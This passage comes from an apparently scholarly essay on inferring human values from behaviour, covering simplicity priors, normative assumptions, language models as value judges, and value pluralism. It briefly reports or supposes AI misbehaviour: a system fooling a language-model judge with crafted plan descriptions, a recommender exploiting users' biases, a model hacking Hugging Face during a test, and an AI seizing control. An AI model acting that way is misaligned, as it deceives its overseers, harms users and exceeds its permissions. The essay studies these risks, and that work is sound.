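Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule that extracts someone's goals from their behaviour. Kokotajlo replies that physicists have not finished their search either, and that nobody in either field works by testing every possible program, starting with the shortest.

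Their remaining argument is that judgments of rationality vary with the judge. In one study, American and Indian participants gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, participants disagreed about which choices were rational in the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles on which common choices violate the standard theory of rational choice. Some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one answer. A decomposition would therefore have to contain information about the judge, which is not in the policy.

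This evidence shows that people find different decompositions reasonable. It doesn't show that none of those decompositions is close to the minimum complexity, which the conjecture requires. If one of them were, simplicity would still select a sensible account of the person, though perhaps not the one a particular judge would have given.

### Whether a person's errors are extra information

In an exchange with Kokotajlo, Armstrong agrees that the conjecture has much weaker formal support than the rest of the argument. He defends it with what he calls the bias function, which measures how far each of the person's actions falls short of the best one available. This function follows a trivial pattern for the degenerate pairs but not for the sensible one.

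He compares the two kinds of pair to zip files compressed as far as possible. The file for a degenerate pair unpacks into a photograph, which stands for the policy, and a blank image. The file for the sensible pair unpacks into the same photograph and a detailed image, which stands for the bias function. If the detailed image is at least slightly independent of the photograph, the sensible pair's file has to be larger.

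Kokotajlo objects that this begs the question. If his hypothesis is true, the detailed image is not independent, because the shortest program for the photograph already contains everything needed to draw it. With B for the bias function, Armstrong's argument needs two claims:

K(sensible pair) is at least about K(π, B)

K(π, B) is well above K(π)

The upper claim holds, because a short program can compute both the policy and the bias function from the sensible pair. The two men disagree about the lower claim, which the comparison with zip files assumes. Armstrong concedes that there might be a simple way to construct the bias function from the policy, but he thinks that claim needs support and that the failure to find such a construction is evidence against it.

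Kokotajlo is right that the step is missing. The failure to find a construction is also weaker evidence than Armstrong suggests. The hypothesis implies a recipe that is easy to state, which is to find the shortest program that reproduces the policy and split it into a planner and a reward function. But nobody could have used it, because no algorithm can find shortest programs in general. Philosophers and economists have been looking for rules that people could apply, so their lack of success is weak evidence against this one.

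None of this is evidence for the hypothesis, and Kokotajlo says he does not believe it. He argues only that the paper has not ruled it out.

### The negated pair

A sensible decomposition, (p, R), and its negation, (−p, −R), are about equally complex, and this comparison does not depend on the conjecture. Kokotajlo thinks this argument also proves too much. Any theory has an inverted version in which the changes cancel out, so if we could not use simplicity to distinguish the two, it would be useless everywhere. He thinks we can, because the inverted theory is the original with an inversion added, and a search ordered by length reaches the original first.

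That explanation works for the example in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay that proposes "Angel General Relativity", a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations predict. A program for this theory has to contain the equations as well as a description of the angels.

Simplicity does not separate a decomposition from its negation. Negating a decomposition twice restores the original, so each is the other with minus signs added, and neither is more basic. One might be a few bits shorter in a particular programming language, but that would depend on details such as whether the language's designers chose to store rewards or costs.

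A commenter on Armstrong's work makes the same point with a chess computer that scores each outcome and picks the move with the highest score. A second program reverses the sign of every score and picks the move with the lowest. If the second program runs on hardware that stores plus and minus signs the opposite way, it activates the same wires in the same pattern as the first program does on ordinary hardware. So even a complete physical record of the machine would not show whether it was pursuing high scores or avoiding low ones.

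Simplicity can fail to separate errors from values and still serve well in physics, where a tie between equally predictive theories is usually harmless. As *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains, an engineer can use either of two theories that make identical predictions and get the same results. But a machine that maximises what a person wants will act very differently depending on which of two equally predictive accounts of that person it adopts. A comment on the essay gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every day and has never tried heroin. One account treats drinking the coffee as a mistake, while another treats avoiding heroin as the mistake, since the person would behave as if they wanted it once they had tried it.

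Kokotajlo answers that physicists also need more than predictions, and gives the question about launch codes as an example. One commenter replies that a good predictor could answer that question without separating laws from conditions. It would receive everything observed so far, followed by a video of the codes appearing online, and predict what comes next.

Another comment identifies what seems to be the most serious weakness in the parallel. The history of the universe shows the laws acting on many different states, so they can be inferred from many pairs of inputs and outputs. An observer of one person sees a single policy, produced by one planner from one reward function, and never sees the reward function.

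### When there may be no reward function to find

The Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis also assumes that the shortest account of a person contains a planner and a reward function. One commenter would be astonished if people's behaviour were driven by trying to maximise a reward function in their heads. If it isn't, the shortest program for the policy will consist of other parts, and the simplest planner and reward will probably be a degenerate pair constructed from that program. Kokotajlo replies that this may be true but that the paper doesn't argue for it.

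In an appendix to his critique, he expects something similar. He thinks that better theories of the brain will introduce new concepts, and that the simplest generator of a person's behaviour will have many components that do not divide neatly into two kinds. People would then have to decide which components a machine should be faithful to and which it should try to surpass. Those debates may depend on philosophical questions and have no resolution, so he concludes that Occam's razor is definitely not sufficient in this sense.

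The television example shows how this could happen. For the record of ten evenings, simplicity favours the plain model because it needs one number fewer than the pull model. Once evenings without the sofa have refuted the plain model, the two remaining models contain the same numbers and differ only in whether the 2 counts towards what the person values. Simplicity can help to reveal a separate influence of strength 2, but not whether an assistant should serve it or correct for it.

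Kokotajlo also considers a person who professes concern for the poor but gives little, gives conspicuously and gives to ineffective causes. This person may want to help but be held back by several separate failings. A simpler explanation is that they want other people, and themselves, to believe that they care. Kokotajlo is inclined to accept the simpler explanation, and takes the case as a sign that people already use something like Occam's razor to judge motives. The cynical explanation may well be right here, but a rule that favours short explanations is biased against anyone with many weaknesses, because falling short of a goal in several unrelated ways always needs a longer explanation than never having had the goal.

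Kokotajlo's last doubt concerns programs that are short but extremely slow. A short program might simulate a simple universe until it evolves inhabitants who simulate our universe and write out someone's policy for the program to read. This could be among the shortest ways to generate the policy, yet it would contain no usable account of what the person wants. Kokotajlo suggests that penalising running time might help, but he is unsure. Such a penalty would count heavily against this program, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that it leaves the indifferent decomposition close to the minimum.

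### What people say about themselves

Another commenter on Kokotajlo's critique argues that the theorem leaves out most of the evidence. People say that they would exercise instead of watching television if they were more rational, and they would deny wanting nothing at all. The commenter thinks a decomposition should have to fit statements like these as well as the policy, which would seem to rule out the degenerate decompositions. The theorem would still apply to a mind picked at random from all possible minds, but an observer studying an alien from our own universe could also use evidence about how its species had evolved and what it seemed to say about its values. Physicists have no comparable testimony about where the laws of nature end and the initial conditions begin.

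Armstrong replies that making a statement is also an action, so a degenerate decomposition predicts what the person says as accurately as it predicts their behaviour involving the television. To treat the statement as evidence of what the person wants, the observer has to assume that the speaker is sincere and knows what they want.

Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, extends this to all human writing and to the policies of every living person. One of the simplest explanations of this record is that everyone is always rational and produces sentences for their effects, as a dishonest politician does. His example is a remark attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. Before taking this as evidence of anyone's preferences, a sensible reader would ask whether the quotation was genuine, what Herodotus had experienced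 and how war has changed since. Each question relies on an existing understanding of beliefs, preferences and biases.

The reply is correct for an observer who already knows the whole policy, but real observers do not, and for them sincerity has testable consequences. If people who say they wish to exercise go on to join gyms, avoid the sofa and exercise when nothing tempts them, the simplest way to predict all this may well be to posit an inner state that their words report. Speech can therefore help reveal how a person's motives are organised. Better predictions would not settle whether the state behind "I should be exercising" has more authority than the state behind another episode.

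Ordinary science also relies on assumptions about what its evidence shows. A thermometer is useful only if the height of the mercury tracks temperature. But a physicist who gets this wrong will eventually make a false prediction, whereas someone who misreads a person's regret may never make one. Pain research is a closer comparison. Scientists cannot feel a patient's pain, but they accept that a patient who reports pain is usually in pain, and almost nobody regards that assumption as arbitrary. So needing a normative assumption does not by itself make goal inference hopeless or unscientific, and much depends on how modest the assumption can be.

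### How weak the assumption can be

A comment on *Reward learning summary* proposes a prior that assumes little more than that people tend to get what they want. It favours planners that would earn an agent a high average reward on randomly chosen reward functions, with simpler functions more likely to be chosen. The commenter thinks this prior would remove the impossibility result.

A small calculation shows how much it would achieve. The calculation uses the five planners that can explain why someone always picks television over exercise and, for simplicity, draws the reward for each activity uniformly between −1 and 1.

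| Planner | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Picks the action with the higher reward | 0.33 |
| Adds a pull of 1 to television, then picks the higher | 0.17 |
| Picks television whatever the rewards | 0 |
| Reverses both rewards, adds a pull of 1 to television, then picks the higher | −0.17 |
| Picks the action with the lower reward | −0.33 |

Assuming that people are competent breaks the tie between each decomposition and its negation, which simplicity could not do. It also counts against the planner that ignores rewards. But the planner that never makes mistakes scores highest, and the friend's account, in which the person fails to resist the television, comes second. The assumption is enough to establish that people generally pursue what they want, but it pushes the observer towards treating every lapse as a preference.

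Another commenter accepts this kind of error as progress. The commenter expects that an AI would infer values that were wrong but related to the right ones if it assumed human values are simple and people are fairly good at fulfilling them. In the commenter's view, such an AI might end up keeping drugged brains in vats. Armstrong doubts that the result would be even that close.

The observer needs some examples to identify lapses. In what Armstrong calls the optimistic scenario, a handful is enough. Someone labels a case of anchoring as a bias, and adds that people are at least weakly rational and often fail to think of options they have never seen. An algorithm uses these labels to form rough categories of preference, belief and bias. It can then treat psychology papers and novels as information about people, rather than as mere behaviour, and use them to refine the categories.

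In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few labels to separate them. Armstrong argues that paying more for chocolate because of an irrelevant number, which is a bias, is formally very similar to paying more because it tastes better, which is a preference. The first effect, called anchoring, may resemble a taste more closely than it resembles hindsight bias or racial bias. The brain also reuses its parts, as when moral judgments about purity draw on disgust. An algorithm trained on a few labels would then make large errors in cases the labels didn't cover. Greater intelligence would not help, because the categories themselves would be poorly defined.

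Sammy Martin, commenting on the essay, suggests that comparing what people do with what they approve of could reduce the number of labels needed. He assumes that a person's preferences stay the same whether they are acting or judging an action, while many of their biases do not. For example, people discount the future more heavily in their choices than in their stated views. If someone approves of an evening of exercise but then watches television, the mismatch would point to a bias in either the approval or the choice.

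This would show where a conflict lies but not which side is mistaken, since approval has its own biases. At one point Martin calls approval only "differently" biased, and he accepts that some explicit information about what counts as a bias would still be needed. He regards how much his method would save as an empirical question. Armstrong found the suggestion useful.

### Looking inside the brain

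An observer might hope to do better by examining the brain that produces behaviour and speech. Steven Byrnes, another commenter on the essay, asks whether a perfect model of the human brain would help. He guesses that Armstrong would say no, unless the observer also had a function that took a snapshot of the brain and returned the person's beliefs, preferences and biases.

Armstrong answers by distinguishing three levels of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge lets us predict the agent's output for any input. White-box knowledge adds the algorithm that produces the output. Structured white-box knowledge also includes what each part of the algorithm does, such as which module holds beliefs and which holds preferences. He thinks simplicity is a very effective guide for getting from black-box to white-box knowledge, but not for then working out what each part of the algorithm does.

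But the same algorithm can be labelled in several ways. Suppose two modules both receive observations and both feed into a third that selects actions. An observer could call either of the two "beliefs" and the other "preferences" without changing the diagram. They could also shrink both to wires that only pass information along, and call the rest of the brain the action selector. This labelling is almost the same as the indifferent decomposition, and it is simpler than the sensible labelling because it has no detailed boundaries to specify.

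More demanding definitions rule out some of these labellings. For instance, preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs, and sudden changes in them often accompany a personal crisis. Armstrong treats such statements as more general normative assumptions. But they seem closer to part of the meaning of "preference" than to value judgments, so some of the necessary premises may be uncontroversial.

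One commenter thinks simplicity may do more to separate errors from values than Armstrong allows, because dividing a program into reusable parts makes it shorter. In hockey, the teams switch ends after the first period. If a description keeps each team's aim separate from its skills, only the aim has to change, but a description that mixes them must be rewritten from scratch. Someone watching hockey sees the same planner pursue two different aims, which someone observing a single fixed policy does not. If people's motives are modular in this way, the shortest account of the brain may contain something recognisable as preferences.

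Armstrong doubts that the division that best compresses a brain is also the one that best isolates what the person wants, but he agrees that the question is worth testing empirically. Even if the two divisions matched, the result wouldn't show whether the person wants an outcome or its opposite. A team that wants to concede but always acts against that aim would play both periods exactly as a team trying not to concede would.

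### Preferences as a stance

Armstrong has a deeper reason for expecting these difficulties. He thinks "this person prefers exercise" expresses a stance, a way of interpreting the person that an observer adopts for some purpose, rather than a fact about the world.

He takes the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. An observer who adopts what Dennett calls the intentional stance treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and desire given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. This works well for a computer program that plays Go, but for a planet it is better to think about matter and physical laws. The observer can check the choice of stance by seeing how good the predictions are.

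Armstrong's preference stance, like Dennett's intentional stance, attributes preferences to people. It also allows for irrationality, as he thinks Dennett's does in practice. But the preference stance aims to find out what a person wants so that someone can satisfy it, and a stance that predicts well may be no good for that. Armstrong imagines a superintelligent AI that has all the world's video feeds and predicts human behaviour perfectly, but still concludes that people are fully rational. He writes that it "would not be wrong".

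People rarely notice the difference between working out what others want and predicting what they will do, because for them the two go together. Armstrong suggests that human empathy evolved to use the same machinery for both. Using it to understand someone's goals therefore also improves predictions. He compares this to explaining a storm by saying that Thor is angry. The explanation is easy for a human, who already has the machinery for understanding anger, but far more complex than electromagnetism for a mind without it.

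The stance view fits awkwardly with the original paper's abstract, which says that simplicity cannot distinguish "the true decomposition" from harmful alternatives. If attributing preferences is only an interpretation, there is no true decomposition to find. In the body of the paper, Armstrong and Mindermann are more careful and define a reasonable decomposition as one compatible with human judgments about rationality. On that definition, their result is that simplicity does not reproduce those judgments. This is weaker than claiming that the truth about a person's wants is hidden, but it matters just as much to someone building an assistant.

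The commenter with the chess computer accepts that reward functions are interpretations, but thinks that good and bad experiences are not. Misery may differ physically from happiness in a way that flipping the sign of a reward function could not reverse, just as a ball rolls more easily down a real mountain than up it, whichever direction a map labels "down". A machine that understood this difference would have a fact about the person to work from. Another commenter replies that people might be avoiding misery by accident while trying to avoid its opposite. To rule this out, the observer would still have to assume that people aim for the good experiences. That assumption is about as weak as a normative assumption can be, and it would settle which sign is right but not how to weigh a pleasant evening on the sofa against the wish to have exercised.

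If human judgment is the standard, a machine could try to copy the part of the brain that interprets other people and use it to separate errors from values. Armstrong considers this approach and describes the same two possibilities. Perhaps a few examples and an encyclopaedia article on theory of mind, the human ability to attribute mental states to others, would be enough to locate that part. Or that part may be so mixed up with the rest of the brain that only an observer who already had a human theory of mind could identify it.

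## The reply that language models already contain the needed judgments

Large language models might make it unnecessary to find the part of the brain that interprets other people. These models learn to predict text, and much of that text is about what people wanted and where they went wrong. Armstrong, who helped prove that behaviour alone cannot reveal a person's goals, now thinks language models have learned the assumptions an observer needs to infer those goals.

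### Assumptions as labels

*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) compares normative assumptions to the labels that people attach to training examples. In supervised learning, these labels give the program the right answer for each example, while an unsupervised program looks for patterns in raw data. Gorman and Armstrong conclude from the theorem that a program cannot learn human values unsupervised and needs at least some labelled examples, with the normative assumptions as the labels.

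They express the gap using entropy, H, which measures how uncertain an observer is about something:

H(R, p) > H(π)

The normative assumptions have to remove the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the whole policy.

Some of these assumptions come from people's shared theory of mind. For example, someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you, which is not good. Others are preferences about one's own preferences, such as that moral values matter more than tastes, or that an assistant should ignore prejudices a person doesn't know they have. Others are rules for extending preferences to new and unexpected situations.

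Gorman and Armstrong think that writing out a full list of assumptions by hand would be "prohibitively complex", partly because people are unaware of many of the assumptions they make. A programmer who corrects an obvious error in the data, for example, may add an assumption without noticing. Gorman and Armstrong expect developers to work by trial and error, adding a few assumptions, seeing what the system learns and revising them.

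### Kasparov and his daughter

Armstrong's proposal to use language models responds to a challenge from Stuart Russell, who doubted that the theorem mattered in practice. Russell's example was a game that Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won against the computer Deep Blue in 1997. It would be ridiculous to suppose that Kasparov was trying to lose and won by mistake, which is the negated decomposition of the obvious explanation that he was trying to win and succeeded.

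Armstrong agrees that it would be ridiculous to say Kasparov was trying to lose at chess and failed, but this has happened to Armstrong himself. He sometimes tried to let his young daughter win without making it obvious, and won anyway because she missed the opening he had left for her. The same explanation is absurd for Kasparov because he was playing in public for $700,000. It would be quite plausible if he had been playing his own young daughter for 700,000 Monopoly dollars. An observer needs to know what such differences mean to people, and the theorem implies that a machine will not acquire this knowledge automatically.

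Armstrong tried both situations on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. In one prompt, Kasparov plays Deep Blue for the prize and moves his queen to d3, when d4 would have been better. In the other, he makes the same move against his young daughter, whom he is trying to encourage to play. In each prompt, Armstrong asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. GPT-3 answered that he definitely wanted to beat Deep Blue. For the game against his daughter, it answered that nobody could be certain, but that he probably cared more about her enjoying herself.

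Bayes' rule shows what the model contributed:

odds after seeing the move = odds before seeing the move × likelihood ratio

Suppose a champion trying to win is as likely to play d3 by mistake as one trying to lose discreetly is to play it on purpose. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so an observer learns nothing about the player's goal from the move. The observer's conclusion depends entirely on the odds before the move, which might be 1,000 to 1 that Kasparov wants to beat Deep Blue but only 1 to 2 that he wants to beat his daughter. GPT-3 had learned something like these odds from human writing.

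Armstrong still holds that the theorem is true. The language model helps because it provides normative assumptions. He concludes that language models overcome the problem of learning people's goals from their behaviour, with two reservations. A machine's words have to refer to the same things in the world as ours, and it has to extend concepts such as "flourishing" to new situations roughly as people would.

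Two short prompts are weak evidence, and they also supply facts that an assistant watching a real game would have to work out for itself. Both describe the move as poor, and the second includes the fact that Kasparov wants to encourage his daughter.

### The argument in four premises

Armstrong does not present the argument in numbered steps, but it needs these premises:

1. Human writing records people's judgments about which actions were mistakes.
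2. A language model that learns to predict this writing learns the judgments.
3. Someone can get the judgments out of the model reliably.
4. They are the right judgments for an assistant to act on.

The claim that writing records judgments of error is the easiest to defend, since novels, advice columns, apologies and psychology papers are full of them. Writing can also convey basic assumptions that people rarely state because they seem too obvious. A novelist may never say that shouting is a sign of anger, but the other characters will react as though it is, and a program that predicts the next sentence can learn from that. A more serious gap is that most people's lives never appear in print. A model may have learned a great deal about why people watch too much television but have no information about why a particular person does.

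This premise is a partial answer to Christiano's point that predicting people accurately only lets an assistant imitate them. If the assistant can also predict what a sensible friend would call a mistake, it can depart from the person's behaviour wherever the friend would object. But it is then imitating the friend, so it can improve on the person's choices but not on the friend's judgment. That may be enough for an evening at home, but it helps less with designing a city, where nobody's judgment is clearly good enough to copy.

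However accurately a language model predicts what people will call a mistake, its accuracy does not help to show that an assistant should act on those judgments. Somebody still has to decide that it should, and that decision is a normative assumption.

Experiments can test whether language models learn these judgments. Tracking what people count as a mistake helps a model predict text accurately, but the model might instead learn a shortcut, such as associating prize money with wanting to win. If models do learn the judgments, this supports Armstrong's optimistic scenario, in which a few labels are enough.

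Getting the judgments out takes more than a single question. Armstrong suggests asking the model a series of questions, such as what the person probably prefers, how to check that answer and what further information would help. A commenter on his essay proposes instead using the language model as the error model in IRL, so that it predicts behaviour from a described goal. They argue that this would be more reliable because people describe behaviour more accurately than goals. But the model might still predict the same behaviour from several goals, and a person's real goals may be too complicated for any description in its training text to capture.

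The answers also depend on how developers have trained the model. Another commenter repeated Armstrong's prompts and got similar answers from a version of GPT-3 post-trained on human feedback. The base model, trained only to predict text, gave a wide range of creative answers that were useless for the purpose. So some of the reliability came from choices OpenAI made after training the model to predict human writing.

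Even reliable answers might become unreliable once a powerful system acts on them. Armstrong points out that "ensure human flourishing" is much easier to achieve if one can change what the words mean. A commenter replies that this is a danger only if the system pursuing the goal also controls how the words are interpreted, and that a separate language model has no reason to distort them. Armstrong answers that the system could try to fool the language model. A model that gives sensible answers to a curious person may therefore give bad ones to a system that searches for plan descriptions the model will approve.

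There is also a danger in having the right judgments. A model that has learned which of people's actions are mistakes has learned how to cause those mistakes. Gorman and Armstrong illustrate this with a simulated system that recommends one video a day out of a choice of 1,000. The probability that the user watches the whole video is

exp(−d² − t²),

where d is the distance between the video and what the user enjoys, and t is the distance between the video's tricks, such as cliffhangers, and those the user is most susceptible to. Watching a video that the user does not enjoy enough leaves them worse off than doing something else.

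A system that knows the user's preferences and weaknesses, and tries to get videos watched to the end, succeeds about 77 per cent of the time but leaves the user worse off by about 2.4 points. A system that always picks the video the user would most enjoy gets only about 46 per cent of its videos watched to the end, but leaves the user better off by about 3 points. These figures depend on the formula Gorman and Armstrong chose, so they illustrate the danger but don't measure how large it is.

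Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is safer for a machine to learn values directly than to learn people's errors and deduce their values from behaviour. This is hard to do with a language model, because it learns about values and errors from the same text.

### Knowing what people value and pursuing it

The two systems in the simulation know the same things about the user and differ only in what they aim for. This distinction is central to a dispute about what language models show, which Matthew Barnett began with *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). Barnett argues that GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year, weakens an older worry about AI. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, had long warned that human values are too complex to specify. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, imagined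 someone asking a genie to get their mother out of a burning building. The genie throws her out of it, because the wish specified only her distance from the building.

Barnett observes that GPT-4 generally does what people mean and can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person. He expects that later models that handle both images and text could serve as an adequate "human value function", a program that rates how good a described outcome is. Another program could then consult the model before acting.

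He claims that people can get usable answers about human values from the model. He thinks this goes beyond understanding those values, because a machine that understood them might lie about them or say nothing. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI's researchers expected an advanced AI to be unable to understand them.

One commenter sums up the argument by saying that a program describing human values from scratch may be very long, but one that calls GPT and asks it what is good is very short. Using the short program for goal inference would replace Gorman and Armstrong's unmanageable list of assumptions with the single assumption that the model's answers are a good guide to what people value.

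A critic replies that "dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good" is just as short an instruction, and nobody thinks it would solve the alignment problem. Others object that a stranger would not know the context and would be too slow to consult about every decision, whereas a language model could be part of the system and share its knowledge. These advantages would make the advice better, but they would not give the system any reason to follow it.

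Yudkowsky similarly writes that since 1996 he has never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He regards forming accurate beliefs as theoretically straightforward and shaping a system's preferences as theoretically hard. One reason is that bad predictions give a system grounds to correct its false beliefs, but having the wrong preferences need not make its predictions any worse. Yudkowsky thinks the complexity of human values matters because it makes them harder to get into a system's preferences, however well the system can predict them.

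Barnett accepts the distinction, so this reply does not refute his narrower claim about specifying values. He also doubts that the gap between knowing and caring is as wide in practice as Yudkowsky suggests. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he grants that GPT-4 might predict human morality without caring about it. He finds it more plausible that the model's good behaviour extends to new situations much as a person's would, though he adds that this does not prove smarter systems will be easy to align. One of his defenders asks how anyone could know that current models merely predict human preferences rather than share them. Vojta Kovarik, who is more sceptical, says that current models do care about people's preferences, and that the difficulty is making powerful models care robustly, even under far more pressure to achieve a goal.

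Developments since 2023 make Barnett's optimism harder to extend to newer systems. *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay on the technical difficulty of alignment, argues that training on human text is safer than reinforcement learning, and that many reasons for optimism about language models apply less than they once did. A commenter on Armstrong's recent work mentions an OpenAI model that hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skills. A model that capable could presumably have explained why people would object to the hack.

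Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher whose writing Barnett discusses, does address the claim about specifying values. He thinks the hard part is finding goals that would still be good if a very powerful system pursued them as far as possible, and that answering ethical questions as well as an ordinary person is not enough to find them. Barnett responds that GPT-4 can nearly match whatever ability ordinary people have to find such goals. Soares answers that people do not have this ability, at least not directly. Careful people might find such goals through long deliberation, but small errors in how a model represents that deliberation could lead it to very different conclusions.

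Barnett and Soares seem to mean different things by "human values". Barnett means the judgments people give when asked, and GPT-4 is good evidence for his view in that sense. Soares means what people would endorse after far more reflection than anyone has yet done, and GPT-4's answers are much weaker evidence about that. A household assistant may need only the judgments Barnett describes, as long as its plans stay within situations that people can judge. Even so, it could not learn what a particular person wants from a general value function. It might know that most people in its user's situation wish they had exercised, but it would still have to find out whether its user does.

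### Values that conflict without anyone being mistaken

Gorman and Armstrong's list includes rules for settling conflicts within one person's preferences. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, gives a reason to doubt that a language model could work out such rules if its training text leaves them out. He starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that all true things are connected in a simple web and lies do not fit into it. If that is right, a model could use the truths it has learned to fill gaps and correct errors. For example, someone who knows that Paris is west of Prague can infer that Prague is east of Paris.

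Queloz argues that this works for geography but may not for values. Like Spizzirri, he relies on value pluralism, Berlin's view that some values conflict and have no common measure. When two beliefs about geography conflict, at least one must be wrong. But if honesty requires telling a friend the truth and kindness requires keeping quiet, both requirements can be genuine. Knowing one requirement does not help a model infer the other or determine which matters more in a given case.

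This makes mistakes harder to identify. Armstrong and Mindermann suggested treating expressions of regret as evidence of what a person wants. Queloz points out that people also feel regret after choosing well, because the value they gave up was a real loss. A father who leaves a good job to look after a sick child may regret it for years without thinking he made a mistake. Human writing contains both kinds of regret, so a model that treated every sad remark about a choice as an admission of error would misjudge the choices people find hardest.

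Researchers have tried to build models that represent such conflicts. Queloz discusses Kaleido, which was trained on about 218,000 values, rights and duties that GPT-4 had generated for 31,000 situations. Given a lie that protects a friend's feelings, Kaleido lists considerations such as honesty and the friend's well-being, and scores each for relevance. Queloz thinks such lists are useful reminders. But the score is closer to an estimate of how likely GPT-4 was to mention the value than to a judgment of how much the value should count.

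Queloz also argues that no model can make the final judgment on someone's behalf. Suppose a person is choosing between philosophy and consulting, and a model has accurately listed everything they would consider relevant. The person still has to decide what matters most to them, and may discover this only by deciding. If so, their preference may not yet exist when an observer tries to infer it.

The objection is weaker against Armstrong's proposal than against a machine that discovers moral truths for itself. Armstrong needs a model to predict what people would judge to be a mistake, and those judgments can follow patterns even if the values behind them conflict. Queloz accepts that a model could in principle predict which considerations people would find relevant, and could learn this for an individual user. Many mistakes, such as dropping a phone in a canal, also involve no conflict between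 values like liberty and equality.

Queloz's conclusion is also conditional. If pluralism is true, values will be harder for models to learn than geography, though he allows that other ways of going beyond the training data may emerge. The part of his objection that still stands concerns choices such as the one between philosophy and consulting, where an assistant can set out the considerations and leave the decision to the person. It could treat the television evenings the same way if the person is still deciding how much exercise matters to them.

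### Situations nobody has described

Of the items on Gorman and Armstrong's list, existing text is least likely to contain the rules for new and unexpected situations. Armstrong has worked on this problem for several years, at first under the name concept extrapolation. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview on the AI alignment podcast AXRP, he placed it at the very centre of alignment. Some extrapolations are trivial, such as recognising that a car in a slightly different colour is still a car. Extrapolation is harder when a change in how one understands the world makes it unclear what an old concept refers to.

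Armstrong returned to the problem in 2026 with a series of LessWrong posts titled *Value Generalisation Program*. *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026), posted on 31 August, sets out the practical part of the case. Value generalisation is his term for an AI's ability to extend human values correctly to situations that neither it nor people have met before. He claims that AI systems need this ability to be aligned, and that developers have to build it deliberately, because making models larger or correcting their failures one at a time will probably not produce it.

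His argument has the same basis as the theorem. A system can test its factual concepts against the world and discard those that do not help it predict. It might find that modelling atoms predicts events better than using concepts such as "human" or "money". But it cannot learn from observation whether it has extended a value correctly, and it cannot drop the concept of a human from its goals just because the concept has stopped being useful for prediction. *Value generalisation theory of change* argues that a system with unlimited computation and observation could learn to generalise about facts, but that generalising about values would still involve moral choices that observation does not settle.

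Armstrong thinks people deal with an unfamiliar situation by noticing that it is new in a way that matters, picking out the relevant concepts, and weighing them to reach a verdict. He thinks language models are good at weighing concepts, but only once they have the right ones. A loving relationship can sound like slavery, or slavery like an ideal arrangement, if the description leaves out what is central.

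Armstrong tested this with an old story in which Plato defines a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes holds up a plucked chicken. He gave Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, a misleading version in which Diogenes grips a small, pale fellow by the neck and argues that he is too stupid to be human. The model answered that the fellow was clearly human. Its answer mentioned the resemblance to the story and even recommended using a chicken instead, but did not raise the possibility that the fellow was one. This is a single trick question, and a person given only this description might well have answered the same way. Still, it shows how much a judgment can depend on the wording of the description.

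Another of Armstrong's examples is telling a machine to rely on the uncoerced feedback of a reliably informed person, which might help it find out what counts as a mistake. *Value generalisation theory of change* argues that the phrase is meaningful but that nobody can define it formally, and that it does not cover everything people want. For example, nobody wants an AI to take over the world so that it can question people under ideal conditions. The phrase is hard to apply even to the television evenings, since people may disagree about whether starting the next episode automatically interferes with a free choice.

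Some commenters expect extrapolation to be easier than Armstrong does. One suggests that concepts such as "human" may be natural categories that any good model of the world would contain, in which case a capable model should extend them well. This is more convincing for "human" than for "flourishing", which means different things to different people. Another thinks language models generalise worse than people, but by less than many assume. Armstrong cites self-driving cars, which still need human oversight because they do not respond consistently to new situations. He admits that both sides can see the evidence as strongly confirming their views, since engineers keep fixing particular failures and new ones keep appearing.

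His case does not depend on language models continuing to fail. He thinks work on values becomes more urgent if they learn to generalise about facts as well as people do, because a system could then become very powerful without extending human values correctly.

Armstrong also suggests, as a partial answer to this difficulty, that a system could stop and ask a person when it recognised that its values might not apply. This would be useful long before the system could extend those values unaided. An assistant with a limited job would also need to settle fewer moral questions, since most people agree that it should not defraud or deceive anyone and should ask when unsure. The system would still have to know when to ask. In a case that is new to everyone, the person may have no settled judgment and will have to form one, perhaps relying on the system's description of the situation.

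## Proposals that do not separate errors from values

Researchers in AI and welfare economics have made several proposals that avoid splitting behaviour into errors and values. If people have no settled judgment about some choices until they think them through, an observer could define what they want as the judgment they would eventually reach. The observer would then not have to infer a reward function from their behaviour or decide which of their actions were mistakes, but may still have to make a similar decision elsewhere, for example about which answers to trust.

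### Values as the outcome of deliberation

Christiano turned to deliberation because he doubted that anyone could specify people's limits well enough. A commenter on his essay suggested treating people as reasoners with limited computing power, whose easy choices reveal more about their goals than their hard ones do. For example, almost anyone would decline to shoot themselves in the foot, but the same person may well lose the foot if keeping it depends on correctly saying whether some distant digit of pi is even. The observer should conclude that the question was too hard. Christiano agreed that people have limited computing power, but objected that the proposal left the difficult part to the observer's starting assumptions about which goals and limits are likely, and he was pessimistic about finding the right ones. He preferred to use the person's policy to guide a process of deliberation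 and to define value through that process.

The lookup table from his easy goal inference problem can illustrate this, because some of its sequences of observations would help the person think. In one, they spend a month trying both kinds of evening, read about how other people felt after years of each, argue with friends, and then say how they want to spend their time. The assistant looks up π(h), the person's answer after that sequence h, and acts on it. This requires no planner or reward function, so the theorem about decompositions does not prevent it. The assistant can also do better than imitation, because the person's answer after a month's thought may differ from what they do on an ordinary evening.

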